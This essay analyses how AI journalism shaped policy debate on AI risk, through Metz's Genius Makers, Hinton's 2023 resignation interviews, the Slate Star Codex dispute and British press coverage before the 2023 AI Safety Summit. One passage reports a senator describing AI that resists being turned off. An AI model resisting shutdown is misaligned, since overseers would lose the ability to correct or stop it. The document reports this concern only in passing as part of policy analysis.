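# AI journalism and its influence on policy debate about AI risk

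## How reporting on AI could influence policy

AI journalism is reporting on artificial intelligence, the companies that develop it and how their products affect people. Most of it is short, such as a technology site's description of what a new model can do and what it costs. Columnists add opinion, usually based on facts that others gathered. Long-form reporting is less common and takes longer. It includes books, magazine investigations and extended newspaper features based on the reporter's own interviews and documents. Newspapers such as The New York Times, the news agency Reuters, the magazine The New Yorker and the news site Vox produce it, as do a few authors who spend years on a single company. Product news mostly repeats what a company has announced, while a long-form piece can include what the company kept private, such as an internal memo, a contract or a dispute on the board.

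Reporting on AI companies can influence policy because legislators cannot easily observe what those companies do. Much of what legislators know comes either from the companies themselves or from reporters.

### Extinction risk and present harms

Reporters write about two kinds of danger from AI, and people who worry about one often complain that the other gets too much coverage. Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Present harms are damage that AI systems already do, such as wrongful arrests, harm to children, and pressure on a town's water or electricity. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted the negative effects of AI reported by news outlets in 27 countries into six categories, only one of which was existential risk.

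Present harms and extinction risk call for different reporting. A reporter investigating a present harm can draw on victims, case files and data. Allaham and colleagues credit investigative journalists with helping to expose the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the problems of COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A reporter covering extinction risk has no such records, but can establish what informed people expect, how a company tests its models, and whether its executives keep their promises under pressure from deadlines or competitors. Stories about extinction risk therefore tend to become stories about the people in charge, and how persuasive they are depends on whether readers think those people's character is evidence about the danger.

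### Agenda-setting and framing

According to one influential claim, news coverage may not change what people conclude, but it changes which issues they think about. Scholars call this agenda-setting. McCombs attributes the media's agenda to countless daily decisions by many journalists and their supervisors, so the term does not imply a plot.

The founding study is McCombs and Shaw (1972), *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, chosen at random from the electoral rolls of five precincts. They included only people who had not firmly decided how to vote, since these seemed the most open to campaign news. Interviewers asked each voter which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over the same weeks, they coded the political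 content of the nine outlets that supplied nearly all the town's campaign news: four local newspapers, The New York Times, Time, Newsweek, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They counted prominent items separately from minor ones.

The voters' priorities matched the media's almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967 for prominent items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be an exact match. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than the news about the candidate they leaned towards, which suggests they weren't picking up only news about their own side.

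Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare a whole town with a whole set of outlets, over a handful of issues, at one moment. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove the effect, but they argued against two rival explanations. The first was that voters and editors were reacting separately to the same events, which they thought implausible because hardly any voters saw the campaign except through the media. The second was that editors were covering what readers already cared about, and against this they cited research showing that journalists and audiences disagree about what is news. The first reply applies only partly to AI. People who use a chatbot every day can form a view of chatbots from their own experience, but they still depend on reporting to learn what happened at a board meeting.

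Experiments test cause more directly. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch what they believed were recordings of the previous evening's news. The researchers had spliced in old stories about weaknesses in American defence. Over six days, the 13 people who saw these stories moved defence from sixth to second among eight national problems, while its rank did not change in a control group of 15. In a second experiment, stories about defence and pollution had a similar effect, but stories about inflation had none, probably because viewers already rated inflation 18.5 out of 20. The groups were very small and the final questionnaire came a day after the last broadcast, so the results show that coverage can shift priorities, but not how long the shift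 lasts. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran an experiment outside the laboratory by arranging for news outlets to publish stories at randomly chosen times. Twitter discussion of the broad policy area rose by about 62.7 per cent of a normal day's volume, or some 13,000 extra posts over the week.

Agenda-setting concerns how prominent an issue is, while framing concerns what sort of issue it is. The communication scholar Robert Entman, whose definition is reproduced on the teaching page *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, describes framing as selecting certain parts of a subject and making them prominent in order to advance a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment or a remedy. The remedy matters most for law. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024)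 describes three frames that were prominent in American debate about AI. People who use the innovation frame talk about growth and productivity, and they ask for research money and training. The ethics frame covers bias, rights and safety, and is associated with stricter regulation. In the competition frame, the danger is losing to China, a point on which Schiff finds remarkable agreement between the parties. Schiff adds that a separate safety frame has gained ground in recent years.

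When a company builds a model much stronger than its predecessor, an editor can present the news as a story about safety, jobs or the US lead over China. The facts may be identical in all three versions, but legislators who read different versions will tend to favor different bills.

### From attention to law

Most issues that get attention never lead to a law. The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book on American federal health and transport policy. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) summarizes his argument that policy changes markedly only when three normally separate "streams" meet during a brief window of opportunity. Policymakers must be paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal must already exist, and the people with power must have both a motive and an opportunity to adopt it. That motive and opportunity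 may come from the national mood, interest groups or a change of government.

Attention shifts abruptly from issue to issue, while policy proposals take years to develop. Kingdon's answer to this mismatch was the policy entrepreneur, a person who prepares a solution in advance and then looks for a problem to attach it to. He compared such people to "surfers waiting for the big wave".

Journalism mainly draws attention to problems. An exposé can make a danger hard to ignore within days, but designing a licensing system for AI models takes longer. A bill that advances after a major story was therefore probably drafted beforehand, and the story may have had very little influence on its contents. If no bill is ready, or nobody in power wants one, the attention fades. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats as a separate question why governments take up some policies for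 discussion but never adopt them.

DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report complaints that many scholars apply Kingdon's scheme without rigour and define its main terms differently. The scheme is useful for asking why a law passed in one year and not another, but it cannot by itself show that a news story was the reason. Kingdon doubted that news stories often were. After interviewing Washington insiders, he concluded that the press mostly reports what government is already doing.

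Later research found more evidence of press influence. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of whether coverage changes what politicians attend to. Almost half found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any. But the studies that found strong effects had measured symbolic responses, such as what a president mentions in speeches. Those that measured legislation or spending found much weaker effects. Passing a law takes votes, staff and months of work, whereas a politician can respond to a headline with a statement the same afternoon.

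Walgrave and Van Aelst also suggest that coverage should have more influence when the issue is new, when people cannot observe it for themselves, when the reporting is unambiguous and points to a solution, and when one institution is clearly responsible. AI policy meets the first two conditions but fits the other two poorly. Extinction risk fits them even less well than present harms do, because the forecasts are disputed and no single agency is responsible for the risk.

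### Routes from a story to a policy

In the textbook account, reporters expose a wrong, readers get angry, and officials act because voters demand it. Rachel Kramer's review of *The Journalism of Outrage*, a study of investigative reporting, calls this the Mobilization Model and explains that the book challenges it. One weakness of the model is that officials may react before the public does. According to Walgrave and Van Aelst, politicians treat heavy coverage as a sign of what the public cares about, whether or not it is one. A story can therefore change a politician's behaviour without changing public opinion.

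Reporting can also influence policy more directly, through officials and their staff. In *Media and agenda setting*, Cook, Tyler and colleagues (1983) built an experiment around a single media event and questioned the public, interest group leaders and policymakers about it. The public and the policymakers both came to see the issue as more important. Policy changed too, but journalists and government staff had been working together, and the researchers concluded that the shift in opinion was not the cause. One case cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason not to assume that public anger causes every reform that follows it. And if officials contributed to the reporting, the story was not purely an outside influence on government.

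Reporting can also influence policy through hearings and lawsuits. Once a reporter publishes an internal document, a senator can ask the executive who signed it to explain it under oath. A lawyer can cite the article in a complaint. American courts generally do not accept a news article as proof of what it reports, but the lawyer can use it to work out which records to demand, and those records can be proof. Leaked documents sometimes have an effect very quickly. After the Panama Papers, an international investigation of offshore companies, a prime minister resigned almost immediately and official inquiries opened, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

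News stories also prompt other sources to come forward. An employee who has kept quiet might read that a colleague with the same worry has talked, and then contact the reporter, a regulator or a lawyer. This effect is hard to measure because sources have good reasons to hide that they came forward. In a small industry where contracts restrict what staff may say, it could still matter more than the number of readers.

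### Access and its rules

Access means the interviews, visits and documents that a company or person can grant a reporter or withhold. A few conventions govern how reporters use what they learn this way. On the record, the reporter may quote the source by name. On background, the reporter may use the information but must describe the source in agreed terms, such as "a person familiar with the board's thinking". Off the record usually means that the reporter may not publish the information. Newsrooms differ on the details, so a careful reporter settles the terms before the conversation starts. Under an embargo, a company shares material early and the reporter promises not to publish the story before a set time.

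At many magazines, a fact-checker who did not write the article goes back to sources and documents to confirm each claim. The subject of the article therefore learns roughly what will be published and can correct errors, but does not get to approve the text. A publication that allowed subjects to approve articles would give up part of its independence, meaning its freedom to publish what the evidence shows, whatever sources, owners or funders prefer.

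Allaham and colleagues call journalists "structurally independent" of AI companies, in contrast to researchers on the companies' payroll. AI companies don't pay journalists' wages, though some publishers have commercial ties to AI developers. But journalists still depend partly on the companies for information. A company with a new model can give one reporter two days in the laboratory and an hour with the chief executive, and send another only the press release. A reporter who publishes something damaging may get only the press release next time, while a competitor gets the interview. Book authors depend even more on access, because a narrative needs scenes that only the people who were there can describe.

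A company can influence coverage without threatening a reporter, because the reporter knows it can withdraw access. Access can also affect how a reporter frames a story without any pressure, since someone who spends months among engineers may come to see the problems as they do.

Companies' leverage over reporters is limited because they want coverage, and they lose some of it when they shut out a large newspaper. Reporters without access turn to former employees, court filings and leaked papers, which are often where the damaging material was anyway. The people who supply this material have their own interests, and a dismissed executive is no more neutral than a press office. Reporters with access can also learn facts that no outsider would have found. It therefore helps readers to know what a reporter had to agree to in order to get a story.

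### Four tests of influence

None of the routes is visible in the mere fact that a law followed a story. Four tests help to tell influence from coincidence.

1. Did the story come first, before the official had started to act?
2. Is there a trace, meaning a public record, such as a bill, letter or hearing transcript, in which an official names the story as a reason for acting?
3. What else could explain the action?
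4. What changed in policy, as opposed to speeches and promises?

Suppose that in March a newspaper publishes memos from a company that sells a tutoring chatbot to schools. The memos show that the company's own testers had warned that the chatbot gave pupils advice on hiding eating disorders, and that managers released it anyway. In September the state passes a law requiring outside tests before schools buy such products. The newspaper's reporting appears to have led to the law.

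The dates are less tidy. A senator filed the bill in April, but a teachers' union had sent her the draft the previous November. The story preceded the vote and came after the proposal. There is a trace: at a hearing in May the senator held up the article and read from the memos. This is good evidence that she found the article useful. It is poor evidence that she would have done nothing without it, because she already had a bill and needed a reason for colleagues to support it. (Had she never mentioned the article, that would not have settled the matter either, since officials do not always say what moved them.)

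Other events could also explain the law. Parents had sued the company in February, and a neighbouring state had passed a similar law the year before. A stronger reason to doubt the article's influence is that the union's lawyer supplied the memos. In that case one campaign produced both the article and the law, and the law would have followed the article even if no legislator had read it. The law takes effect in two years and exempts products that schools already own, including the chatbot in the story.

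At most, one could fairly claim that the article helped a finished bill pass, perhaps sooner or by a wider margin. A stronger claim would need different evidence, such as a committee chair who had blocked the bill all winter letting it through the week after publication and telling the committee that the article was the reason.

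## Cade Metz's "Genius Makers" and Geoffrey Hinton's warning

Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) tells the history of modern AI through the researchers who built it and the companies that competed to hire them. Metz covers AI for The New York Times and used to write for Wired. According to the AI writer Calum Chace, he drew on about 400 interviews from eight years at the two publications and did another 100 for the book. No official seems to have cited the book as a reason for acting. But officials responded to its central figure, Geoffrey Hinton. In May 2023, Metz broke the news that Hinton had left Google and was warning that AI was dangerous.

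### Rivalry, money and danger

In 1958 the Cornell researcher Frank Rosenblatt showed that a machine could learn from about 50 examples to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The machine used a neural network, a web of simple units whose connections change during learning. Marvin Minsky, another early AI researcher, attacked the idea, and most of the field dropped it. Hinton, a British-born scientist at the University of Toronto, kept working on neural networks for three decades. In 2012 he and his students won ImageNet, an image recognition contest, and Google outbid Microsoft and Baidu to buy their company for $44 million. Google later paid $650 million for DeepMind, which had 50 employees and no revenue. Metz's other main characters include DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun, who worked on neural networks while they were out of favor and then joined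 Facebook.

Much of the book is about this competition. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Machines that learn*, Seth Stern compared the companies' pursuit of a few researchers to the recruitment of top American football prospects. He thought Metz was less interested in AI's ethics or troubling future uses than in how the researchers had got this far.

Metz did write about harms that were already present, or close to it. In 2015 Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. A pornography filter wrongly flagged Black people far more often than white people. Google employees revolted over plans to work with the US Department of Defense, and Chinese companies helped their government build facial recognition that could track the Uighur minority.

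The question of extinction risk arises with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do anything a human brain can do. *AI’s humble beginnings and potentially sinister future*, a review in the Los Angeles Times, found that Metz treated believers in AGI fairly but clearly sided with people who thought it was a long way off, if it came at all, and who preferred to work on the problems of existing technology. Chace complained that Metz never gave his own view of how far AI had advanced. Both may be right, since a reporter can favor one side through the choice and order of quotations without arguing for it. Hassabis thought AGI might arrive by the end of the century, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought it might take only a couple of decades. Chace, who was more worried, wrote that if either was right, people should be paying much more attention.

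The Los Angeles Times reviewer called the book "essential" for policymakers, politicians and judges. A legislator who read it in 2021 would have found good reasons to work on biased software and surveillance, but few to worry about losing control of AI.

### History told through individuals

A writer who tells the story of a technology through its "geniuses" may come to see the technology as they do. An AI entrepreneur who writes on Substack as muellerfreitag, and who once founded a company with a former doctoral student of Hinton's, described the book as history "from the vantage point of its creators", without meaning this as criticism. Chace noticed that Metz likes and admires many of his subjects. People in the industry recommended the book, including Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose praise appears on the publisher's page alongside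 a line from the Financial Times about Metz's "extensive access".

Still, some of Metz's portraits were unflattering. He described Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, addressing an audience "as if he knew more than anyone else in the room", and wrote that Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had "an almost robotic demeanour". If the Los Angeles Times reviewer is right about where his sympathies lay, Metz also disagreed with Hassabis and Altman about AGI, the subject that mattered most to them. Both regarded it as inevitable and expected it to be overwhelmingly good for humanity.

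The objection is stronger on the question of proportion. Chace divides the story into five phases, and in his summary biased algorithms and fake news are the fourth, a time of "disappointment and disarray" between the boom that began in 2012 and the success of a Google language model called BERT. That is roughly how harm looks from inside an AI company, but someone the software has misidentified would not see it as a phase in the fortunes of a research field.

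Still, there is a good case for the method, because a small number of people made the decisions that Metz describes, mostly in private, and their motives help to explain what they built. Muellerfreitag credited the book with showing that technology reflects the "values, biases, and incentive systems of its makers". Metz's account of the racist errors is an example. He wrote that the American AI field was overwhelmingly white and male, and that its members supplied the pictures from which the networks learned. A history of algorithms alone could easily have left this out. Stories about extinction risk also depend on what informed people expect, so it helps a reporter to have interviewed those people for years and to notice when one of them changes his mind.

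Such a history also dates quickly, because people change their minds. In a CBS (2023) interview that aired on 25 March, Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. He also said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. Just over a month later he told MIT Technology Review, as Fortune (2023) reported, that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. Metz could hardly have reported this fear in 2021, when Hinton, his main character, did not yet have it. But readers who wanted to know about the danger as well as about Hinton needed to hear from researchers who were already worried.

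### Hinton's interviews in May 2023

The Times published Metz's article on 1 May 2023. CNN credited the newspaper with the first report that Hinton, who was 75, had left Google after a decade of part-time work there. Hinton told Metz that he regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." The same day, Fortune repeated the interview's lines about misuse, in which Hinton said he could not see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things.

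It is unclear whether Metz or Hinton proposed the interview, but Hinton had plainly prepared for a week of publicity. He spoke to the BBC, and MIT Technology Review published its own interview on Tuesday. In *The godfather of AI*, written for The Spectator, Ben Lazarus (2023) recalled that the Times announced Hinton's departure ten minutes before the two were due to meet. On Wednesday Hinton told the audience at a technology conference "I'm sounding the alarm", MIT Sloan reported. If Metz had turned the interview down, the news would still have come out within days, perhaps within the hour.

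Hinton described the danger differently to different journalists. He told the BBC that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but might be soon. His reason, as Fortune reported it, was that many copies of one program can learn separately and share what they learn instantly, as though 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. He also talked to MIT Technology Review about the manipulation of elections. In the starkest account, Lazarus reported that Hinton believed AI could wipe out humanity and that he had been sleeping badly for months. A reader of the Times extracts and a reader of The Spectator could have formed quite different ideas of what he feared.

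Hinton objected to one thing in Metz's article. On the day it appeared, he wrote on Twitter that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google "has acted very responsibly". NDTV's *'Godfather Of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Quits Google To Talk About Dangers* reproduced the post.

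According to the Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023), Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he could not speak freely about safety "as long as I'm paid by Google". So his job had been holding him back, as the Times story suggested. But if a scientist resigns in order to criticize his employer, the story is about one company's conduct, and the natural remedy is to investigate that company. Hinton wanted a story about the technology, for which the natural remedy would be rules for every developer. He also pointed out that his praise of Google would be more credible now that he had left. Few sources are famous enough to correct a story as he did. News outlets in India and Germany carried his correction within about a day.

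### What officials did next

Three days after the article, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, according to the White House's (2023) list of participants. Josh Boak's (2023) *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks* reported that the administration was announcing new AI initiatives the same day. The planning almost certainly began before Metz's article appeared, because governments rarely assemble four chief executives and a set of initiatives in three days. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the administration was responding to Hinton.

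The nearest thing to a trace of Metz's report is a British parliamentary exchange, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). On 9 May Lord Birt, a crossbench peer, asked the government what it made of warnings from Hinton and from staff at Google and Microsoft, which he said The New York Times had carried on 7 April. That date belongs to an earlier report than Metz's. Viscount Camrose, answering for the government on 22 May, mostly described a March white paper that had already proposed a register of AI risks and a team to look out for new ones. He added that he and the Secretary of State had met Hinton in May to discuss the risks and the role of government.

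That meeting followed the article, but it also followed Hinton's BBC interview, which British ministers were at least as likely to have come across. The government had begun spending money on AI before either appeared. In the House of Commons debate *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023), the minister Paul Scully said that the government had announced £900 million for computing in March and £100 million in April for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The taskforce's purposes included making those models safe and reliable. The Labour MP Darren Jones had written to ministers at the end of April, asking them to bring countries together to test the most advanced AI.

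A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI in Washington on 16 May. None of the senators mentioned Hinton in their opening statements, which appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet burst into public consciousness. Metz had dated that surge in public awareness to 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, but Hawley evidently credited ChatGPT. Reporters made the connection between the hearing and Hinton themselves. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*, for example, presents his departure as one sign of rising public concern.

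One exchange at the hearing suggests that the extinction warning had made little impression. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, quoted Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and industry critic who was also testifying, replied that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear.

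By July Blumenthal was speaking differently, and he talked about human extinction and AI that resists being turned off in *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript from his office. He credited the three witnesses and other "experts who know firsthand the potential for harm", without naming Hinton. He may well have had Hinton in mind among those experts, since Hinton had signed a widely reported statement on extinction risk at the end of May. Blumenthal also wanted a licensing system for companies doing high-risk AI work. Altman had suggested licences to him in person at the May hearing, so the Times need not have influenced that proposal.

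### The reporter, the scientist and the chatbot

On this evidence, Metz's article had a small effect of its own. It set the hour the news came out and the regretful tone of the first day's coverage. The documented results are a meeting between Hinton and two ministers and a written question that cites a different article, neither of which is a change in policy.

Hinton's standing did more to make his warning news. He had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and he was criticizing work that had made him famous. Joshua Rothman, an editor at The New Yorker, told WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* that Hinton had believed in neural networks when nobody else thought they would work, and had turned out to be right. Journalists, including Metz, helped build that reputation. The story of how Hinton became the "godfather of AI" has "reached mythic status", according to the Centre for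 Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World*. If *Genius Makers* influenced policy, it most likely did so by helping to make Hinton someone whose resignation was news. Nobody can measure that contribution, and Hinton had already won the Turing Award when the book was published.

A reputation is also weak evidence about the future. LeCun shared Hinton's award and was much more optimistic. Yoshua Bengio, the third winner, had signed a letter in March calling for a six-month pause in developing powerful systems. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre after Hinton's resignation said some of the talk of danger to humanity "could be regarded as hype". Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, questioned in an Associated Press interview whose needs the discussion of risk was putting first, given how unevenly present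 harms fall. Hinton's point about copies that pool their knowledge deserves an answer regardless of who makes it, but the coverage gave it far less space than his regret.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably mattered more than either Metz or Hinton. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office until February, told the Associated Press that "the chatbot moment" had turned AI into a national and international conversation. She spoke in April, before Hinton's departure was public. If ChatGPT had not been released, a retiring computer scientist with worries about the distant future might have received only a respectful profile. Hinton would still have had the BBC as an outlet if Metz had not covered him.

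### The Slate Star Codex dispute

After the news about Hinton, a user of LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed extinction risk, noted that the reporter, Cade Metz, had also written a "somewhat infamous" article about Scott Alexander (*Geoff Hinton Quits Google*, 2023). Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote the blog Slate Star Codex under his first and middle names. It was popular with the rationalists, a community devoted to clearer reasoning that overlaps heavily with early AI safety research.

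In June 2020 Alexander deleted the whole blog. He explained in a notice, quoted in *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021), that Metz had said he knew Alexander's surname and would print it because Times policy required real names. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* conceded that anyone could already find the name through Google, but objected that the newspaper had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar cases. Alexander later moved to the newsletter platform Substack and published his name, Scott Siskind, himself.

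Other people soon brought their own quarrels into Alexander's dispute with the Times. Lewis-Kraus (2020), in *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media*, described how prominent technology investors made Alexander "a mascot and a martyr" in a struggle against the paper. *The Framers and the Framed*, published by The Scholar's Stage, pointed out that by the time Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out in February 2021, the participants were arguing about half a dozen separate questions. These included whether the Times should have named Alexander and whether Metz had misrepresented the blog.

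The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, thought Metz had presented rationalism as a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. The economics blog Noahpinion made a criticism that was easier to check. If Slate Star Codex had been feeding right-wing ideas to Silicon Valley's leaders for years, those leaders should have moved right, but by then they had moved left. The political newsletter Slow Boring called Metz's article "terrible" but found Alexander's explanation of it too conspiratorial. The technology journalist Eric Newcomer (*Weekend reading*) publicly defended the article and pointed to the kind of commenters Slate Star Codex attracted.

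The Times had a stronger case for writing critically about Alexander's blog than for printing his surname. A blog with influential readers is a fair subject, and its author has no right to a friendly article. But the surname told readers very little about that influence. Some of the anger arose because people had expected Metz to write a largely positive article about how early Alexander had warned of Covid-19. Whether Metz misled his sources depends on what he told them in private. It would be misleading to promise praise to get an interview and then attack, but a reporter who promises nothing is free to change his mind as he learns more, and readers want that independence.

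There is little evidence that the affair made AI safety researchers less willing to talk to reporters. Alexander told Newcomer that he did not want more articles about himself and would rather not contribute to them. Aaronson, who knew Metz from his reporting on quantum computing, first wrote that he would keep talking to journalists, even Metz, and returned to the question in another post within days. Neither man was working as an AI safety researcher at the time. Two years later, after Hinton had given his news to Metz, the LessWrong users who remembered the article were mainly concerned with getting in touch with Hinton, whom one called "the most high profile and credible public voice on AI risk".

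## The British press and the AI Safety Summit of 2023

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a UK government white paper dated 29 March 2023, proposed leaving AI to existing regulators. Seven months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted 28 countries at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on the dangers of AI, including human extinction. Between the two events, three national newspapers put extinction on their front pages. Policy changed much more in this period than after Hinton's interviews, so there is more that the press could have influenced.

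Spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), a hostile opinion piece, pointed out that the government's 2021 AI strategy had already covered existential risk, though only in three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages.

### A campaigner and an investor

In the week the white paper was published, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought this was far too little. At the end of March, TIME published his essay telling people not to build such systems at all. The magazine later reported that he had by then decided to spend his time spreading this message.

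A forum post, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, reproduces the core of Yudkowsky's argument. It took more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that time, or 30 years. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but if a superhuman system failed in the way he feared, nobody would be alive to try again.

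Within days, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the essay at a White House briefing. He said an expert had predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", according to the transcript in Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room*. Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reported that people laughed, including the press secretary. She replied that the administration had "a comprehensive process in place", according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, but she announced nothing new.

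In mid-April, the Financial Times published an essay about "God-like AI" by Ian Hogarth, who invested in AI start-ups and co-wrote an annual report on the state of the field. He warned that such a system could bring "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race", as quoted in Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). His remedies were milder than Yudkowsky's. He wanted companies to cooperate, spend more on alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) and accept some government oversight. According to a LessWrong post, *Financial Times* (2023), the essay was apparently the most-read story on the newspaper's website for a time. The LessWrong user did not mind the paywall, since it meant "a smaller and more elite audience".

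Both essays were arguments rather than reporting, one by a campaigner and the other by an investor in the industry. The two publications gave them space, readers and an editor's judgement that the argument deserved a hearing. That mattered a good deal. Yudkowsky had been making his case on podcasts since February, but Doocy quoted the version in TIME.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

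The next morning's headlines included "AI pioneers fear extinction" in The Times, "A.I. 'could wipe out humanity'" in the Daily Mail and "AI creators fear the extinction of humanity" in the i. The BBC's *'Covid cover-up' and 'AI extinction fears'* also picked out an objection in The Times from Carissa Véliz, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, who said that the focus on existential risk distracted from "more pressing issues" that some chief executives did not want to face.

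Three front pages in one day is a lot for a technology story, but the other nine front pages in The Independent's *What the papers say* (2023) led with other news. Four led with a dispute over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages. The Financial Times, which had published Hogarth, led with the Turkish president, and the Daily Star led with a whale suspected of spying for Russia.

The news was the list of names, which the organisers had assembled and released themselves, rather than anything reporters had uncovered. Yudkowsky had made much the same prediction in March, but without the support of three chief executives. The list evidently made a difference in Washington. When someone asked the White House about extinction again that week, "no one laughed" this time, according to the newsletter *AI #14*.

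Sunak shared the statement on Twitter the day it came out and told broadcasters, "People will be concerned by the reports that AI poses an existential risk" (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). He wanted them to know that the government was looking at it carefully. This is the clearest sign that coverage affected him, and it is the kind of symbolic response that Walgrave and Van Aelst found to be common. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023), published on the day of the front pages, still described the government as "keenly light touch".

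### What moved Sunak's office

Sunak had already met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement and a week before the front pages. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), published on the day of the meeting.

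Sunak traces the summit to that meeting. In "AI's Mythos Moment," a 2026 episode of the podcast *Tools and Weapons*, he recalled that the three men had come to tell him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected and that political leaders needed to prepare for the risks. He said he thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this."

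TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a different account, based on people who knew about the meeting. They said the conversation began politely with economic opportunities, until Sunak surprised his visitors by turning to the risks. He then invited them to a summit that Britain was already planning. He also asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That declaration was not yet public, so either Sunak had seen it early or the sources had conflated two conversations.

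Neither account is wholly reliable. Sunak gave his three years later, to Brad Smith of Microsoft. Sunak now advises both Microsoft and Anthropic, so he has some reason to remember the company chiefs as public-spirited. TIME's sources were anonymous, and their story flatters the government. The official statement from the day mentions international collaboration but not a summit, so it doesn't settle which account is right. But neither account mentions a newspaper article, and both place the decision to hold a summit before the front pages.

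The companies were close to the government in other ways. When Hassabis appeared beside Sunak in June, The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* noted that he was a government adviser on AI as well as a company chief. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who prepared the summit for Sunak, said in ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford* that having DeepMind in Britain had been "very significant", partly because it gave politicians access to Hassabis. Byline Times (2023) objected to the number of such ties. Its examples included Paul Christiano, a member of the government's AI taskforce who had worked at OpenAI until 2021 and who supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes extinction risk seriously.

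Ministers could therefore hear about extinction risk without reading a newspaper. Press coverage may still have made it easier to act on what the advisers were saying, since a prime minister could be ridiculed for holding a summit on human extinction. Sunak remembered some nervousness among officials, but he attributed it to the six-month deadline and the novelty of the subject.

National ambition is another explanation, and it does not depend on anyone having been frightened. Britain had left the European Union, which was negotiating its own AI law, and could not match American or Chinese spending. According to Clifford, Sunak believed that time to act was limited and that Britain was "small and nimble enough" to do what other AI powers could not. In June Sunak offered London as a home for global AI regulation. Gill, of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thought he deserved credit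 for attempting global leadership, despite complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus".

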